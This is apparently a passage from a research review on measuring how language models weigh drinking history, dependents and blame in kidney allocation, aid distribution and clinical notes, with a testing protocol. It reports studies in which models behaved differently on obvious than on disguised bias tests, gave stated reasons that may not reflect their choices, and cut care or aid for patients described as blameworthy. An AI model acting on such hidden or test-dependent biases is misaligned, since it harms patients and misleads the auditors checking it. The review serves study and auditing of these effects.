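Real rewordings can shift a model's answers in one direction. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. A trivial rewording of the question raised the share of "yes" answers from 87.0% to 94.8%. With enough runs, even a difference like this is statistically significant, although no user would care about it. Yang and colleagues also found significant shifts from rewording in GPT-2 Large, a much older model. Changing a patient's race or gender significantly shifted the model's average probability of refusing pain treatment in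 5 of 28 comparisons, and matched paraphrases did so in 18 of 28.

Acharyya and colleagues suggest trying several harmless rewordings and measuring how far the edited version's result is from the nearest rewording's result. Suppose four rewordings of A's file, all describing the same drinking history, lead the model to pick A in 36%, 40%, 44% and 47% of runs. If the model picks A in 65% of runs when the file says A has never drunk, the nearest rewording is still 18 points away. If it picked A in 49% of those runs, the gap would be only 2 points, and the tester couldn't tell whether the drinking history or the wording caused it.

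### When the model can see its earlier answer

Whether the model can see its earlier answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. Gibson and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini about two patients, then repeated the question with a sentence saying that the medically weaker one was a primary caregiver. The model recommended that patient 81 percentage points more often when it could see its earlier answer, but only 2.5 points more often when it started afresh.

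Gibson and colleagues suggest that the models treated the repeated question as a sign that the new sentence was supposed to matter. But the pattern didn't hold for every model. DeepSeek V4 Flash often changed its recommendation less when it could see its earlier answer. GPT-5.4 and two Claude 4.6 models showed no shift in brief extra tests under the conditions most likely to produce one.

The models were responding to what the sentence meant, so these shifts aren't just general instability. The recommendations didn't change systematically when the researchers repeated the case word for word, or added that one patient had an odd case number and the other an even one. When they made the medically stronger patient the caregiver instead, the recommendations tended to shift towards that patient. The size of the shift depended on the conversation.

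Therefore, neither 81 nor 2.5 is the model's "true" reliance on caregiving. The larger figure is closer to what patients would face if their hospital adds facts to a file during a conversation, and the smaller figure is closer if it submits each complete file separately.

The wording of the attribute also affects how often the recommendation changes. When Gibson and colleagues replaced "lower-income background" with "disadvantaged background", the share of GPT-5-mini's recommendations that switched to the poorer patient rose from 68% to 94%. "Alcoholic" might likewise have a larger effect on a kidney recommendation than "drank heavily for ten years", even if both describe the same history.

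### What a weight means if choices are unstable

Researchers often summarise a model's choices as weights, such as −20 for drinking and +10 for children. This assumes the choices are stable enough to summarise.

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested this with questionnaires from people seeking homeless services in St. Louis. Two small models compared pairs of households, and a program combined each model's choices into rankings by need. When the researchers repeated the process, the correlation between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. The apparent reasons also changed. Living in a car had almost no weight in Llama 3 8B's first ranking of families, but in the second it had the largest weight of any answer, with the opposite sign.

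These results probably exaggerate the instability of current models. The two models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and each run used a new random sample of about 40% of the possible pairs, so the questions differed between runs. In a separate test on ten fixed pairs of households, Pokharel and colleagues found that eight other models, including GPT-4, mostly repeated their choices across ten runs.

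*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models' moral choices fit any ranking. A ranking must be transitive, so a model that judges cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disobedience, must also judge cheating worse than disobedience. Five models, including GPT-5.2, chose the worse of two wrongs, each of which violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Each model was given six sets of examples in two presentation orders, which produced 60 sets of choices in total.

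Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, and only 8 did so decisively, with the model giving at least 90% probability to the higher-ranked option in every pair. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices broke transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models showed a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, but those rankings matched none of the individual sets.

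An invented example with three kidney patients shows how averaging can create an order:

| Choice | Files in the usual order | Files in reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Picks B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Picks A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the usual order, the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In reverse order, it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Averaging the results from both orders puts A first, B second and C third, although the model doesn't follow that ranking in either order.

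The models in Wasson and colleagues' study answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether models' preferences rose steadily along graded series of statements. Reasoning raised the share of series on which GPT-5.4 was consistent from 41% to 59%. Other studies found much more consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest models it tested, and in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of new choices. These findings could both be true, because a ranking can predict most choices when many are easy and still fail on the close ones. A drinking history is most likely to decide those close choices.

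Some of the remaining inconsistency is not random, so more runs would not remove it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found patterns in the inconsistency that noise around a single ranking can't explain, even with the prompt and presentation order fixed.

A model can show reliance on an attribute without ranking the options consistently. It might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, yet still recommend each of them less often when the file mentions heavy drinking. Such inconsistency does more to weaken claims that one attribute is worth a certain amount of another, such as that drinking is equivalent to three extra years on the waiting list. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single scale of value could reproduce models' numerical judgments, such as how much a person would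 pay for different items.

A weight is therefore best understood as an average over stated conditions, not a fixed value stored in the model. "Drinking lowers the recommendation rate by 4 points across these files, wordings and orders" can be true and useful even if the effect varies. But if the effect is −15 points with one wording and +7 with another, the tester should report both. Some attributes will need more of these checks than others. When Dickerson and colleagues reordered their kidney questions or swapped the two patients' positions, the models' choices changed almost only when the patients had different numbers of dependents. The models' broad priorities among age, drinking and dependents stayed much the same.

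### A protocol for a sound test

For the drinking history, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the hospital's instructions and procedure, including whether the model sees earlier answers and how it can decline to choose. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models chose an option labelled "decide randomly" 79% of the time, but only 59% when its label was "decline to choose".
2. Before running the test, write down the expected direction of the effect and the smallest effect that would matter.
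3. Describe the drinking history in several neutral ways, and present the patients in both orders.
4. For each description, prepare a version in which the patient has never drunk and a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. Have a doctor check that the paraphrase keeps the medical meaning.
5. Run every version repeatedly, and record how often the model recommends each patient or declines.
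6. Subtract the average signed effect of the paraphrases from the average signed effect of the drinking edit, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
7. Report the effect for each wording and order as well as the average. If the interval includes zero, report that the test couldn't distinguish drinking from rewording, along with the smallest effect it could have detected.

With 200 cases, three descriptions, two orders, three versions of each file and ten runs, this takes 36,000 responses. It would cost about $80 at the average price per response that Arcuschin and colleagues paid in their audit.

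## Is the attribute a forecast or a judgment of desert?

A careful test can show that Candidate A's drinking history led the model to recommend someone else for the kidney, but not whether the model used that history to predict A's outcome (predictive use) or to judge A less deserving (moral use). Having dependents is ambiguous in the same way. A model might favour a parent because the children would suffer if the parent died, or because having a family suggests the patient will have help at home.

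The distinction matters because people can check a forecast against transplant records and correct it, but no record can settle whether someone who drank deserves a kidney less. Doctors have argued about the question of desert for decades in liver transplantation, where drinking often causes the illness.

### The six-month rule

Many transplant centres have required patients with alcohol-related liver disease to stop drinking for six months before joining the waiting list. According to *Recent advances in alcoholic hepatitis*, the rule began as a way to give the liver time to recover, and by the late 1990s most US transplant programmes and insurers required it.

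*Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis*, a meta-analysis, lists several reasons for the rule. Some are predictions that the liver may improve without alcohol or that the patient may start drinking again after the operation. Another is the fear that giving scarce livers to people with a "self-inflicted disease" would seem unfair to the public and medical staff. A patient turned away under the rule can't tell which reason was decisive.

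Some patients can't wait six months for a transplant. In severe alcohol-related hepatitis, a sudden inflammation of the liver, about 70% of those who don't respond to drug treatment die within six months, most in the first two. Mathurin, Moreno and colleagues (2011) studied 26 carefully selected patients with this condition who received a transplant without the usual wait. After six months, 77% were alive, compared with 23% of similar patients who had no transplant, according to The Hospitalist's *Rethink Liver Allotment Process*. None of the 26 drank during those six months, though three did later.

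Louvet, Labreuche and colleagues (2022), in *Early liver transplantation for severe alcohol-related hepatitis not responding to medical treatment*, compared 68 patients who had early transplants with 93 who had first gone at least six months without alcohol:

| Within two years of the transplant | Early transplant | Transplant after six months' abstinence |
|---|---|---|
| Drank any alcohol | 34% | 25% |
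| Drank heavily | 22% | 5% |
| Survived | 90% | 88% |

The researchers could not rule out that the relapse rate was more than 10 percentage points higher after early transplants, the limit they had set in advance. Heavy drinking was clearly more common, but survival was similar. Predicting that a patient will drink is therefore not the same as predicting that the patient will die, at least over two years.

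Drinking affects survival more over longer periods. *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026* (Ferrarese, Perricone and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of early transplants in which 95% of the patients who stayed abstinent survived for five years, compared with between 53% and 62% of those who started drinking again early.

A forecast of drinking after the transplant would therefore be useful, but six months of sobriety is a weak basis for one. *Steatotic liver disease and liver transplantation* (Colmenero, Crespo and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer abstinence is linked to a lower risk of relapse, but that it is nearly impossible to predict accurately who will stay sober. Even scoring systems that combine several risk factors reach at most 0.80 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a US survey, *Transplant Center Attitudes Toward Early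 Liver Transplant for Alcohol-associated Liver Disease*, only 12.7% of the centre directors who responded believed that six months' abstinence reduces relapse.

These studies concern livers, which alcohol damages directly, and many of the patients drank until shortly before their transplant. Candidate A needs a kidney and has already stopped drinking. A model that scored A lower by analogy with liver patients would need other evidence to support its forecast.

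### Why critics call the rule partly moral

Critics suspect that if six months of sobriety reveals little about future drinking, the rule persists partly because patients are blamed for their disease. *Essential updates 2018/2019*, a review of transplant research, argues that the waiting period reflects "ethical and social ideas" about drinking as self-inflicted behaviour. AASLD, the professional association of US liver specialists, traces doctors' early reluctance to offer these patients transplants partly to a belief that the disease was a moral failing.

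*Liver Transplantation for Alcoholic Liver Disease* reports that when members of the public in Oregon ranked 714 disorders and treatments by priority, they put liver transplants 695th for patients with alcohol-related disease and 364th for other patients. The lower ranking may reflect a judgment that drinkers deserve a transplant less, but some people may have expected drinkers to do worse after the operation. A model's recommendation against a drinker is ambiguous in the same way.

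Defenders of the rule reply that alcohol dependence is a long-term illness and that a period of sobriety shows how well the patient is managing it. According to Ferrarese and colleagues, German guidance still generally requires six months of abstinence before patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis can join the list, although experts can approve exceptions in acute cases.

In *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker*, Hu and Primc (2023) separate blame from prognosis. They point out that an argument from responsibility would allow doctors to give drinkers lower priority even if their prospects were very good. Some ethicists accept a limited version, in which responsibility counts only as a tiebreaker between patients who are equal on every accepted criterion. Hu and Primc think this is justified in very few cases. Like the AMA, they object to singling out drinkers when other patients'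 habits also cause disease. They add that doctors can't measure how much control a patient had over an addiction, and that patients who expect to be judged may hide their drinking. They would rather use waiting time to break ties.

Candidates A and B are close to the tiebreaker case because they have the same medical outlook and have waited equally long. A model that picks B because A used to drink may be applying a principle that some ethicists defend. But their argument concerns people whose drinking caused their organ failure, and A's file does not list drinking as a cause of the kidney failure.

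### Holding the forecast fixed

One way to separate the two uses is to state the same prognosis in both versions of A's file, such as an 85% chance that the new kidney will still be working after five years. If the model used the drinking history only to predict that outcome, changing the history should no longer affect the recommendation.

A tester learns more by varying the stated probability and the drinking history independently. Suppose transplant records put the five-year figure at 80% for former heavy drinkers and 85% for people who have never drunk. The tester writes four versions of A's file, keeps B's file the same throughout, and finds that the model recommends A this often (all figures are invented):

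| Candidate A's history | File states 80% | File states 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Former heavy drinker | 40% | 50% |
| Never drunk | 57% | 65% |

The total effect is the difference between a former drinker with the typical prognosis for former drinkers (40%) and a non-drinker with the typical prognosis for non-drinkers (65%). The tester can split it into a part that runs through the predicted outcome and a remainder:

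65 − 40 = (50 − 40) + (65 − 50) = 10 + 15

Only the stated prognosis changes in the first bracket, and only the drinking history changes in the second. So 10 of the 25 percentage points come from the forecast, and the other 15 come from the drinking history itself. Statisticians call this method mediation analysis.

The split depends on which change comes first. If the tester changes the history first and the prognosis second, the history accounts for 17 points and the prognosis for 8, because the model responds slightly less to the prognosis when A has never drunk. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives 16 and 9. A tester should report the results for both orders if they differ much.

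The remainder may still contain predictions, because past drinking could forecast something that the 85% doesn't cover, such as how long the patient will live or how many appointments they will miss. Stating those outcomes too would narrow the possibilities.

The same approach works for dependents. Louvet and colleagues name a lack of strong family support as a risk factor for relapse in liver patients, so a patient's family is reasonable to consider. But young children need care themselves, and a patient without children may have a devoted sister. If both versions of A's file say that a relative will help at home after the operation, a preference for the version with children is harder to explain as a forecast of support.

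### When the model doubts the stated prognosis

Stating the same prognosis in patients' files doesn't ensure that the model predicts the same outcome for them. It might predict a figure below the stated 85% for a former drinker. This needn't be prejudice, because a careful human reader might also lower the doctors' estimate if it is rough and may have overlooked the drinking.

A forecast slightly below the stated figure can account for much of the remaining 15 points. In the table, raising the stated figure from 80% to 85% raised the former drinker's chances by 10 points, or 2 points for each point of kidney survival. If the model treats the former drinker's 85% as 82%, the lower forecast accounts for 6 of the 15 points. If it treats the 85% as 77.5%, the forecast accounts for all 15, and the model isn't penalising the drinking in itself.

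To make the figure more believable, both versions could say that the estimate already accounts for the patient's alcohol use. The tester can also ask the model for its own forecast in a separate conversation. A model that answers "85%" may be copying the file, so it is better to ask about something the file doesn't state, such as the chance that the kidney will still work after ten years. Ablating the model's representation of drinking wouldn't avoid the problem, because that representation may overlap with its representation of the prognosis.

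### Asking for the forecast and the decision separately

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated forecasts from decisions in emergency medicine. They gave 1,248 versions of written patient cases to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. In one query they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in another they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department. Neither query included the model's answer to the other.

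Comparing the two answers shows how a model weighs two possible mistakes, missing an emergency and sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a decision-maker should send the patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds this threshold:

threshold = cost of an unnecessary visit / (cost of an unnecessary visit + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Yamin and colleagues found the threshold that best explained each model's decisions, given the model's own probabilities, and used it to calculate the relative weight the model gave the two errors. A single threshold for each model and set of instructions generally matched 80% to 100% of the decisions.

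The models were good at ranking patients by urgency, but they differed widely in how much weight they gave to avoiding missed emergencies. That weight could also change with how much reasoning the same model did. When the researchers stated how much worse a missed emergency was, GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned first followed the instruction closely over most of the range. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, and the smallest models hardly responded when they answered without reasoning. A hospital that doesn't state its priorities therefore gets whatever trade-off the model makes.

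In the kidney case, a tester could ask for forecasts of A's kidney survival with and without the drinking history, and ask for the recommendations separately. If the forecasts match but the recommendations differ, the model is probably using the drinking for something other than predicting kidney survival. The tester can then convert the difference into points of survival. In the invented table, a former drinker with a stated survival figure of 85% is recommended 15 points less often than a non-drinker with the same figure. Each extra point of survival raises the recommendation rate by 2 points, so the former drinker would need a figure of 92.5% to be recommended as often. The drinking history therefore has the same effect on A's recommendation as a 7.5-point drop in survival, beyond anything it predicts about the kidney.

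Yamin and colleagues estimated one trade-off for each model and set of instructions and did not compare different kinds of patient, so their results don't show whether any model uses a higher threshold for drinkers. They also found that most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning the stated chances often didn't match how frequently patients needed emergency care.

Blame could also distort the forecast by making a model too pessimistic about drinkers' prospects, just as the AMA's ethics council suspected that prejudice affected doctors' estimates of benefit. The split would then count the effect of blame as predictive use. To detect this, a tester has to compare the model's forecasts with real outcomes.

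### How much weight does the evidence justify?

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, compared how much models rely on a fact with how much that fact predicts. They tested proxies, which are facts that can reveal membership of a group, such as a race, without naming it. They did not test contested attributes, so for the kidney case their method matters more than their figures.

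Each prompt described two simulated patients with 6, 12 or 18 numerical fields, and the model chose which patient should have priority. Two-thirds of the fields always helped to predict a patient's medical risk. The others were proxies, whose values shifted with a group label that the model never saw. Wu and Xiao generated the data, so they knew exactly how much each field predicted risk and could set the proxies' predictive value to zero.

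To measure reliance, they replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group. They then recorded how much more or less often the model chose that patient. They compared the result with two references:

- The true rule that generated the risks shows how much the choice should change for someone with full information.
- A standard statistical model, fitted to the same 80 example patients that the language model saw, shows how much reliance those examples support.

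In the main test, with 12 fields and proxies that predicted nothing, average reliance was zero for the statistical model, 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The GPT figure may be too high, since two repeat runs averaged 21.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies increasingly predictive. The statistical model's reliance on them rose from 0 to 23 points, but the language models' reliance barely changed. For each one-point rise in the statistical model's reliance, that of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by an average of only 0.05 points. In GPT's repeat runs, the rise was larger, at 0.28 points. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the examples justified none and 21 points when they justified 23. A test that measured only the size of the effect would have treated these results as similar, although the first was a serious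 error and the second was about right.

Part of the explanation is that models seem to read larger numbers as signs of greater need. Wu and Xiao divided each useless proxy into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both sets of labels carried the same information:

| Model | Reliance with ordered levels (points) | Reliance with arbitrary codes (points) | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
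|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the ordered levels, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Alcohol use might likewise have a larger effect when a kidney file records it as "level 3 of 4" than when the file describes the same history in words.

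The names of the fields also affected reliance. When the useless proxies had names related to neighbourhoods and occupations instead of biomarkers, Claude's reliance on them rose from about zero without examples to nearly 19 points with 80, even though the examples gave no reason to use those fields. Accuracy was a poor guide to reliance. In one test, the models' reliance differed by almost 17 points while their accuracy differed by only about two.

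Wu and Xiao also had Claude choose which of two patients to call first, using real records of diabetes patients discharged from US hospitals. The proxies were the patient's type of insurance and source of admission. Replacing these with values typical of the other racial group changed Claude's choices by only about 0.2 points on average. But changing a patient's insurance from the private insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, changed the probability that Claude chose that patient by 40.3 points. Under the outcome rule the researchers had set, insurance did predict risk, so Claude was right to use it, but the rule justified a change of only 10.4 points, about a quarter of the change Claude made.

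In one version of the simulated task, the prompt stated the scoring rule and the weight of every field, and the proxies no longer affected Claude's choices. That test used only six fields and one model, but it suggests that a hospital with an agreed formula should include it in the instructions.

In the kidney case, an outside reference could expose an exaggerated forecast. If the records show a 2-point difference in kidney survival between former drinkers and non-drinkers, but the model forecasts 5 points, the extra 3 points are a factual error. The hospital could correct that error by giving the model better data, but a moral preference for non-drinkers would need a different remedy.

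Wu and Xiao's results also give a reason not to call every unexplained effect moral. Their models relied heavily on simulated biomarkers that predicted nothing and that nobody would blame a patient for having. A tester could therefore add a meaningless scale to the kidney files, such as a "level" for the batch in which a laboratory processed the blood sample. An unexplained 15-point effect of drinking would be weak evidence of blame if that scale moved the recommendation by 12 points, but blame would be a much more plausible explanation if the scale moved it by only 1 point.

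## Do current models use responsibility, social worth and dependents?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether models treat people worse for being responsible for their own misfortune, and the results seem to conflict. In one, models favoured the kidney patient who drank less alcohol. In another, newer models agreed that patients were responsible for their drinking or smoking, but mostly recommended choosing between patients at random. In the other two, which concerned money and ordinary medical care, models treated people worse when the text described them as to blame for their situation. Researchers have studied dependents and social worth much less.

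### Forced choices between kidney patients

In a study first posted in 2025, Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 14 pairs of kidney patients that people had judged. The patients differed only in age, drinking and dependents. The researchers told the models in the prompt that a patient who was not chosen would probably die within a year. Each model judged each pair 60 times and had to pick one patient each time.

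When two patients differed only in how much alcohol they drank, the models generally chose the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models' answers varied far less than people's. Each model departed from its usual choice in 0.2% to 6% of responses, while 17% of human answers went against the majority.

The models treated dependents differently. In three pairs that differed only in the number of children, GPT-4o always chose the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer in 65%, 82% and 92% of its responses. But Claude's preference changed with temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At temperature zero, it chose the patient with more children in seven of ten runs on two of those pairs.

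One pair resembles the choice between Candidates A and B. Both patients were 32. One had one child and took one drink a day, and the other had two children and took two drinks a day. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B always chose the patient with more children, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the lighter drinker. Two hospitals using different models could therefore get opposite recommendations, with no sign of uncertainty in either model's output.

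Dickerson and colleagues also tested how much drinking mattered compared with age and health. Their eight patient profiles combined age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). People tended to put age first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked every light drinker above every heavy one, so a 70-year-old with cancer in remission came ahead of a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they could see their earlier answers, but put age first when each question came in a new conversation.

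The researchers then added a coin flip as an option. People chose it fairly often, but the models rarely did, with Claude 3.5 Haiku the main exception. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Further training (fine-tuning) on 3,960 choices made by 132 people made four smaller open models choose more like people. Qwen 3 14B correctly predicted 58% of these people's other choices before the training and 77% afterwards, about as many as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. The four models had originally favoured lighter drinkers less than people did, so matching human choices meant giving more weight to drinking, which a developer may or may not want. The models also learned to flip coins, but often in different cases from people. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person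 had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

### Blame without consequences

Three of Dickerson's co-authors reached an almost opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, from August 2026. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the scenario, two patients needed the same kidney. One used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke, but had stopped, was unlikely to relapse, and had the same prospect of recovery and life expectancy as the other. The model could choose either patient or "decide randomly".

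In an earlier survey that used the same cases, people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit in 67.6% of their answers. Models with reasoning switched on chose that patient 9.4% of the time, and the other models did so 24.7% of the time. Overall, the models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of their responses.

On a five-point scale, the models rated patients' responsibility for their behaviour at 4.43, almost exactly the human average of 4.42. But they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

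Some models differed greatly from these averages. Llama 4 Scout chose the patient without the habit almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4 mini chose that patient in 59% of its responses without reasoning and 46% with it. A hospital using either model couldn't rely on the general finding that models ignore blame.

The researchers also varied whether the patient had known that the habit could cause kidney failure. When the patient had known, the models chose the other patient 24.2% of the time. When the patient had neither known nor had an easy way to find out, the figure fell to 7.5%. The text gave both patients the same prospects, so it is hard to see how information about what the patient had known could improve a medical forecast. The drop is therefore fairly good evidence that some models were judging what the patient deserved. People's ratings of blame, by contrast, barely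 depended on what the patient had known.

### What the models wrote, and the hip-replacement exception

To find out why models chose at random, the researchers collected 450 reasoning texts from five configurations. In 279 of them, the model had rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose randomly. In 97% of those, the text mentioned the patient's responsibility and then gave fairness or equal treatment as the reason for not acting on it.

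This makes it unlikely that the models had overlooked the drinking or smoking. But the evidence is limited, because a keyword search did most of the sorting and the two OpenAI configurations supplied explanations written for the reader instead of their raw reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't release. As with any chain of thought, a model's appeal to fairness doesn't prove that fairness caused the choice.

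The larger models in this test chose randomly in 98% of cases and the smaller ones in 72%. Most of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which chose randomly in only 41% of cases.

The researchers repeated the test with lung cancer treatment and hip replacement. In the hip case, smoking hadn't caused the patient's arthritis, but it raised the risk of infection and poor healing after surgery. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose randomly in every kidney and lung case that involved smoking, but chose the non-smoker 85% of the time in the hip case. DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning chose the non-smoker 33% of the time in the kidney case and 73% in the hip case.

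These two models may have used smoking readily to predict how the operation would go, but much less readily as grounds for blame. Most of the other models hardly changed. On average, models chose the non-smoker in 23% of hip cases, 16% of kidney cases and 12% of lung cases, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

### Obvious and disguised tests

A model may behave differently if a prompt looks like a test of bias. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) examined this by asking 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, using real crowdfunding campaigns as a guide.

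In an obvious test, which Lukk calls transparent, the requests in a prompt are identical except for the attribute under test. For example, four people might tell the same story about losing a job but have names that suggest different races. In a disguised test, the stories differ too, so no single prompt looks like a comparison between races. As in a factorial design, each race still appears equally often with each story and in each position across all the prompts, so the average amounts can reveal an effect of race.

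| What differed | Type of test | Share of prompts with an equal split (median model) | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Obvious | 100% | $36 |
| Race | Disguised | 2% | $121 |
| Gender | Obvious | 100% | $25 |
| Gender | Disguised | 28% | $102 |
| Cause of need | Obvious | 3% | $469 to $795 |

An auditor who ran only the obvious tests would have concluded that most of these models didn't use race or gender when dividing money. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the obvious race tests. When Lukk asked for a ranking instead, some models avoided one by giving tied ranks, which the instructions didn't allow. This happened in 13.6% of the obvious gender tests but only 2.4% of the disguised ones.

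The models gave people very different amounts depending on the cause of their need. In one set of rent requests, the person could no longer get to work because of a car accident, engine trouble they had put off checking, or a crash linked to drunk driving. In a fourth version, the drunk driver had started counselling. Across all the stories, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had made an ordinary mistake, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Taking steps to change added $795.

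These differences are large relative to an equal share, which was $2,000 in this test. Together they imply that someone who had taken steps to change received about as much as someone who had made an ordinary mistake, but about $365 less than someone with an outside cause. Grok 4.20 raises the average increase for taking steps to change, because it gave such people $3,508 more. Without Grok, the average increase would be roughly $590.

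It isn't clear how much of this was blame. Lukk's requests didn't hold the forecast fixed, and a model might expect someone who is still drinking to fall behind on the rent again. In disguised tests with the usual instructions, the median gap between an outside cause and an ordinary mistake was $165. It rose to $381 with instructions about who most deserved support, and to $280 with instructions about who would benefit most, so the models may have used the cause partly to predict what the money would achieve.

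### Blaming language in medical notes

A doctor's choice of words can also imply that patients are responsible for their condition. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such wording on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences in each note with language expressing blame or contempt for the patient, or doubt about what the patient said.

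The cirrhosis note concerns a man with alcohol-related liver disease who wants a referral for a possible transplant. In the neutral version, he has been abstinent for 18 months and has missed some medication because he had trouble getting to the pharmacy. In the altered version, he "claims to have remained abstinent" and has been "intermittently noncompliant". The laboratory results are the same in both. Each model chose among four plans, ranging from a reminder to follow treatment to hospital care with a transplant referral. The researchers scored the least intensive plan 0, the two middle ones 50 and the most intensive 100, then compared each model's scores on the two versions.

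All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when given the altered notes. A single altered sentence produced a statistically significant change, and more altered sentences produced a larger one. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's age, race or gender. The reduction in care was greatest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their recommendations most, and GLM-5 least.

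Language expressing doubt reduced care more than language expressing blame. Blame had a larger negative effect on the models' ratings of how much they liked and respected the patient and how likely the patient was to exaggerate or ignore advice. This pattern suggests that the reduction in care wasn't simply punishment. A note that a man "claims" to be sober gives some reason to think he may be drinking, and a model could lower its forecast for him as a result. The doctor's suspicion would then affect the patient's care even if it was baseless.

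Some of the edits also changed more than tone. In the sickle cell note, a patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became one who "frequently overuses oxycodone". The study had no paraphrase baseline, so part of the effect of a single sentence could come from rewording alone. Rewording is unlikely to explain the larger effects, though, because they went in the same direction in all nine models.

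Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Setting the model to reason as much as possible reduced the effect on care but did not remove it, and it helped less when the note contained more stigmatising language. For the cirrhosis note, reasoning barely reduced the effect in Gemini 3 Flash when many phrases had been altered. Asking each model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well than reasoning. Neither remedy improved the ratings of liking and respect much.

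The researchers concluded that models have trouble recognising the language that sways them. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026) describes a study in which models showed somewhat more promise at detecting stigmatising language, but their accuracy depended heavily on settings. Larger models did best at low temperatures. Huang and colleagues had already set the temperature to zero, so temperature probably doesn't explain why the rewriting failed.

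### Why the results differ

The four studies set up the decision in different ways:

| Study | What the model decided | Could it treat people equally? | Did the text give everyone the same prospects? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Who gets one kidney | Yes, when it could flip a coin | No | Lighter drinkers favoured |
| *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* | Who gets one kidney | Yes, by choosing randomly | Yes | Mostly random |
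| Lukk | How to share $10,000 | Yes, by splitting equally | No | Less for self-caused need |
| Huang and colleagues | How to treat one patient | No comparison between patients | No | Less intensive care |

Having an option to treat people equally doesn't explain the conflict. The models Dickerson tested could flip a coin but rarely did. The models Lukk tested could always split the money equally, but the median model did so in only 3% of the tests that varied the cause of need. The option's wording also matters little. When *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin", five models still chose it 74% of the time, only slightly less often than before.

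Those researchers instead attribute the gap between the two kidney studies to how the patients differed. Dickerson's patients differed in ways that many people accept as relevant, such as age. Their own patients were identical except for a past habit, and the text stated that both had the same prospects. But three of Dickerson's 14 pairs also differed only in drinking, and the models still rarely flipped a coin, so making patients otherwise identical is not enough to make models choose randomly. The statement about equal prospects probably matters more, because without it a model can treat drinking as a sign of worse health.

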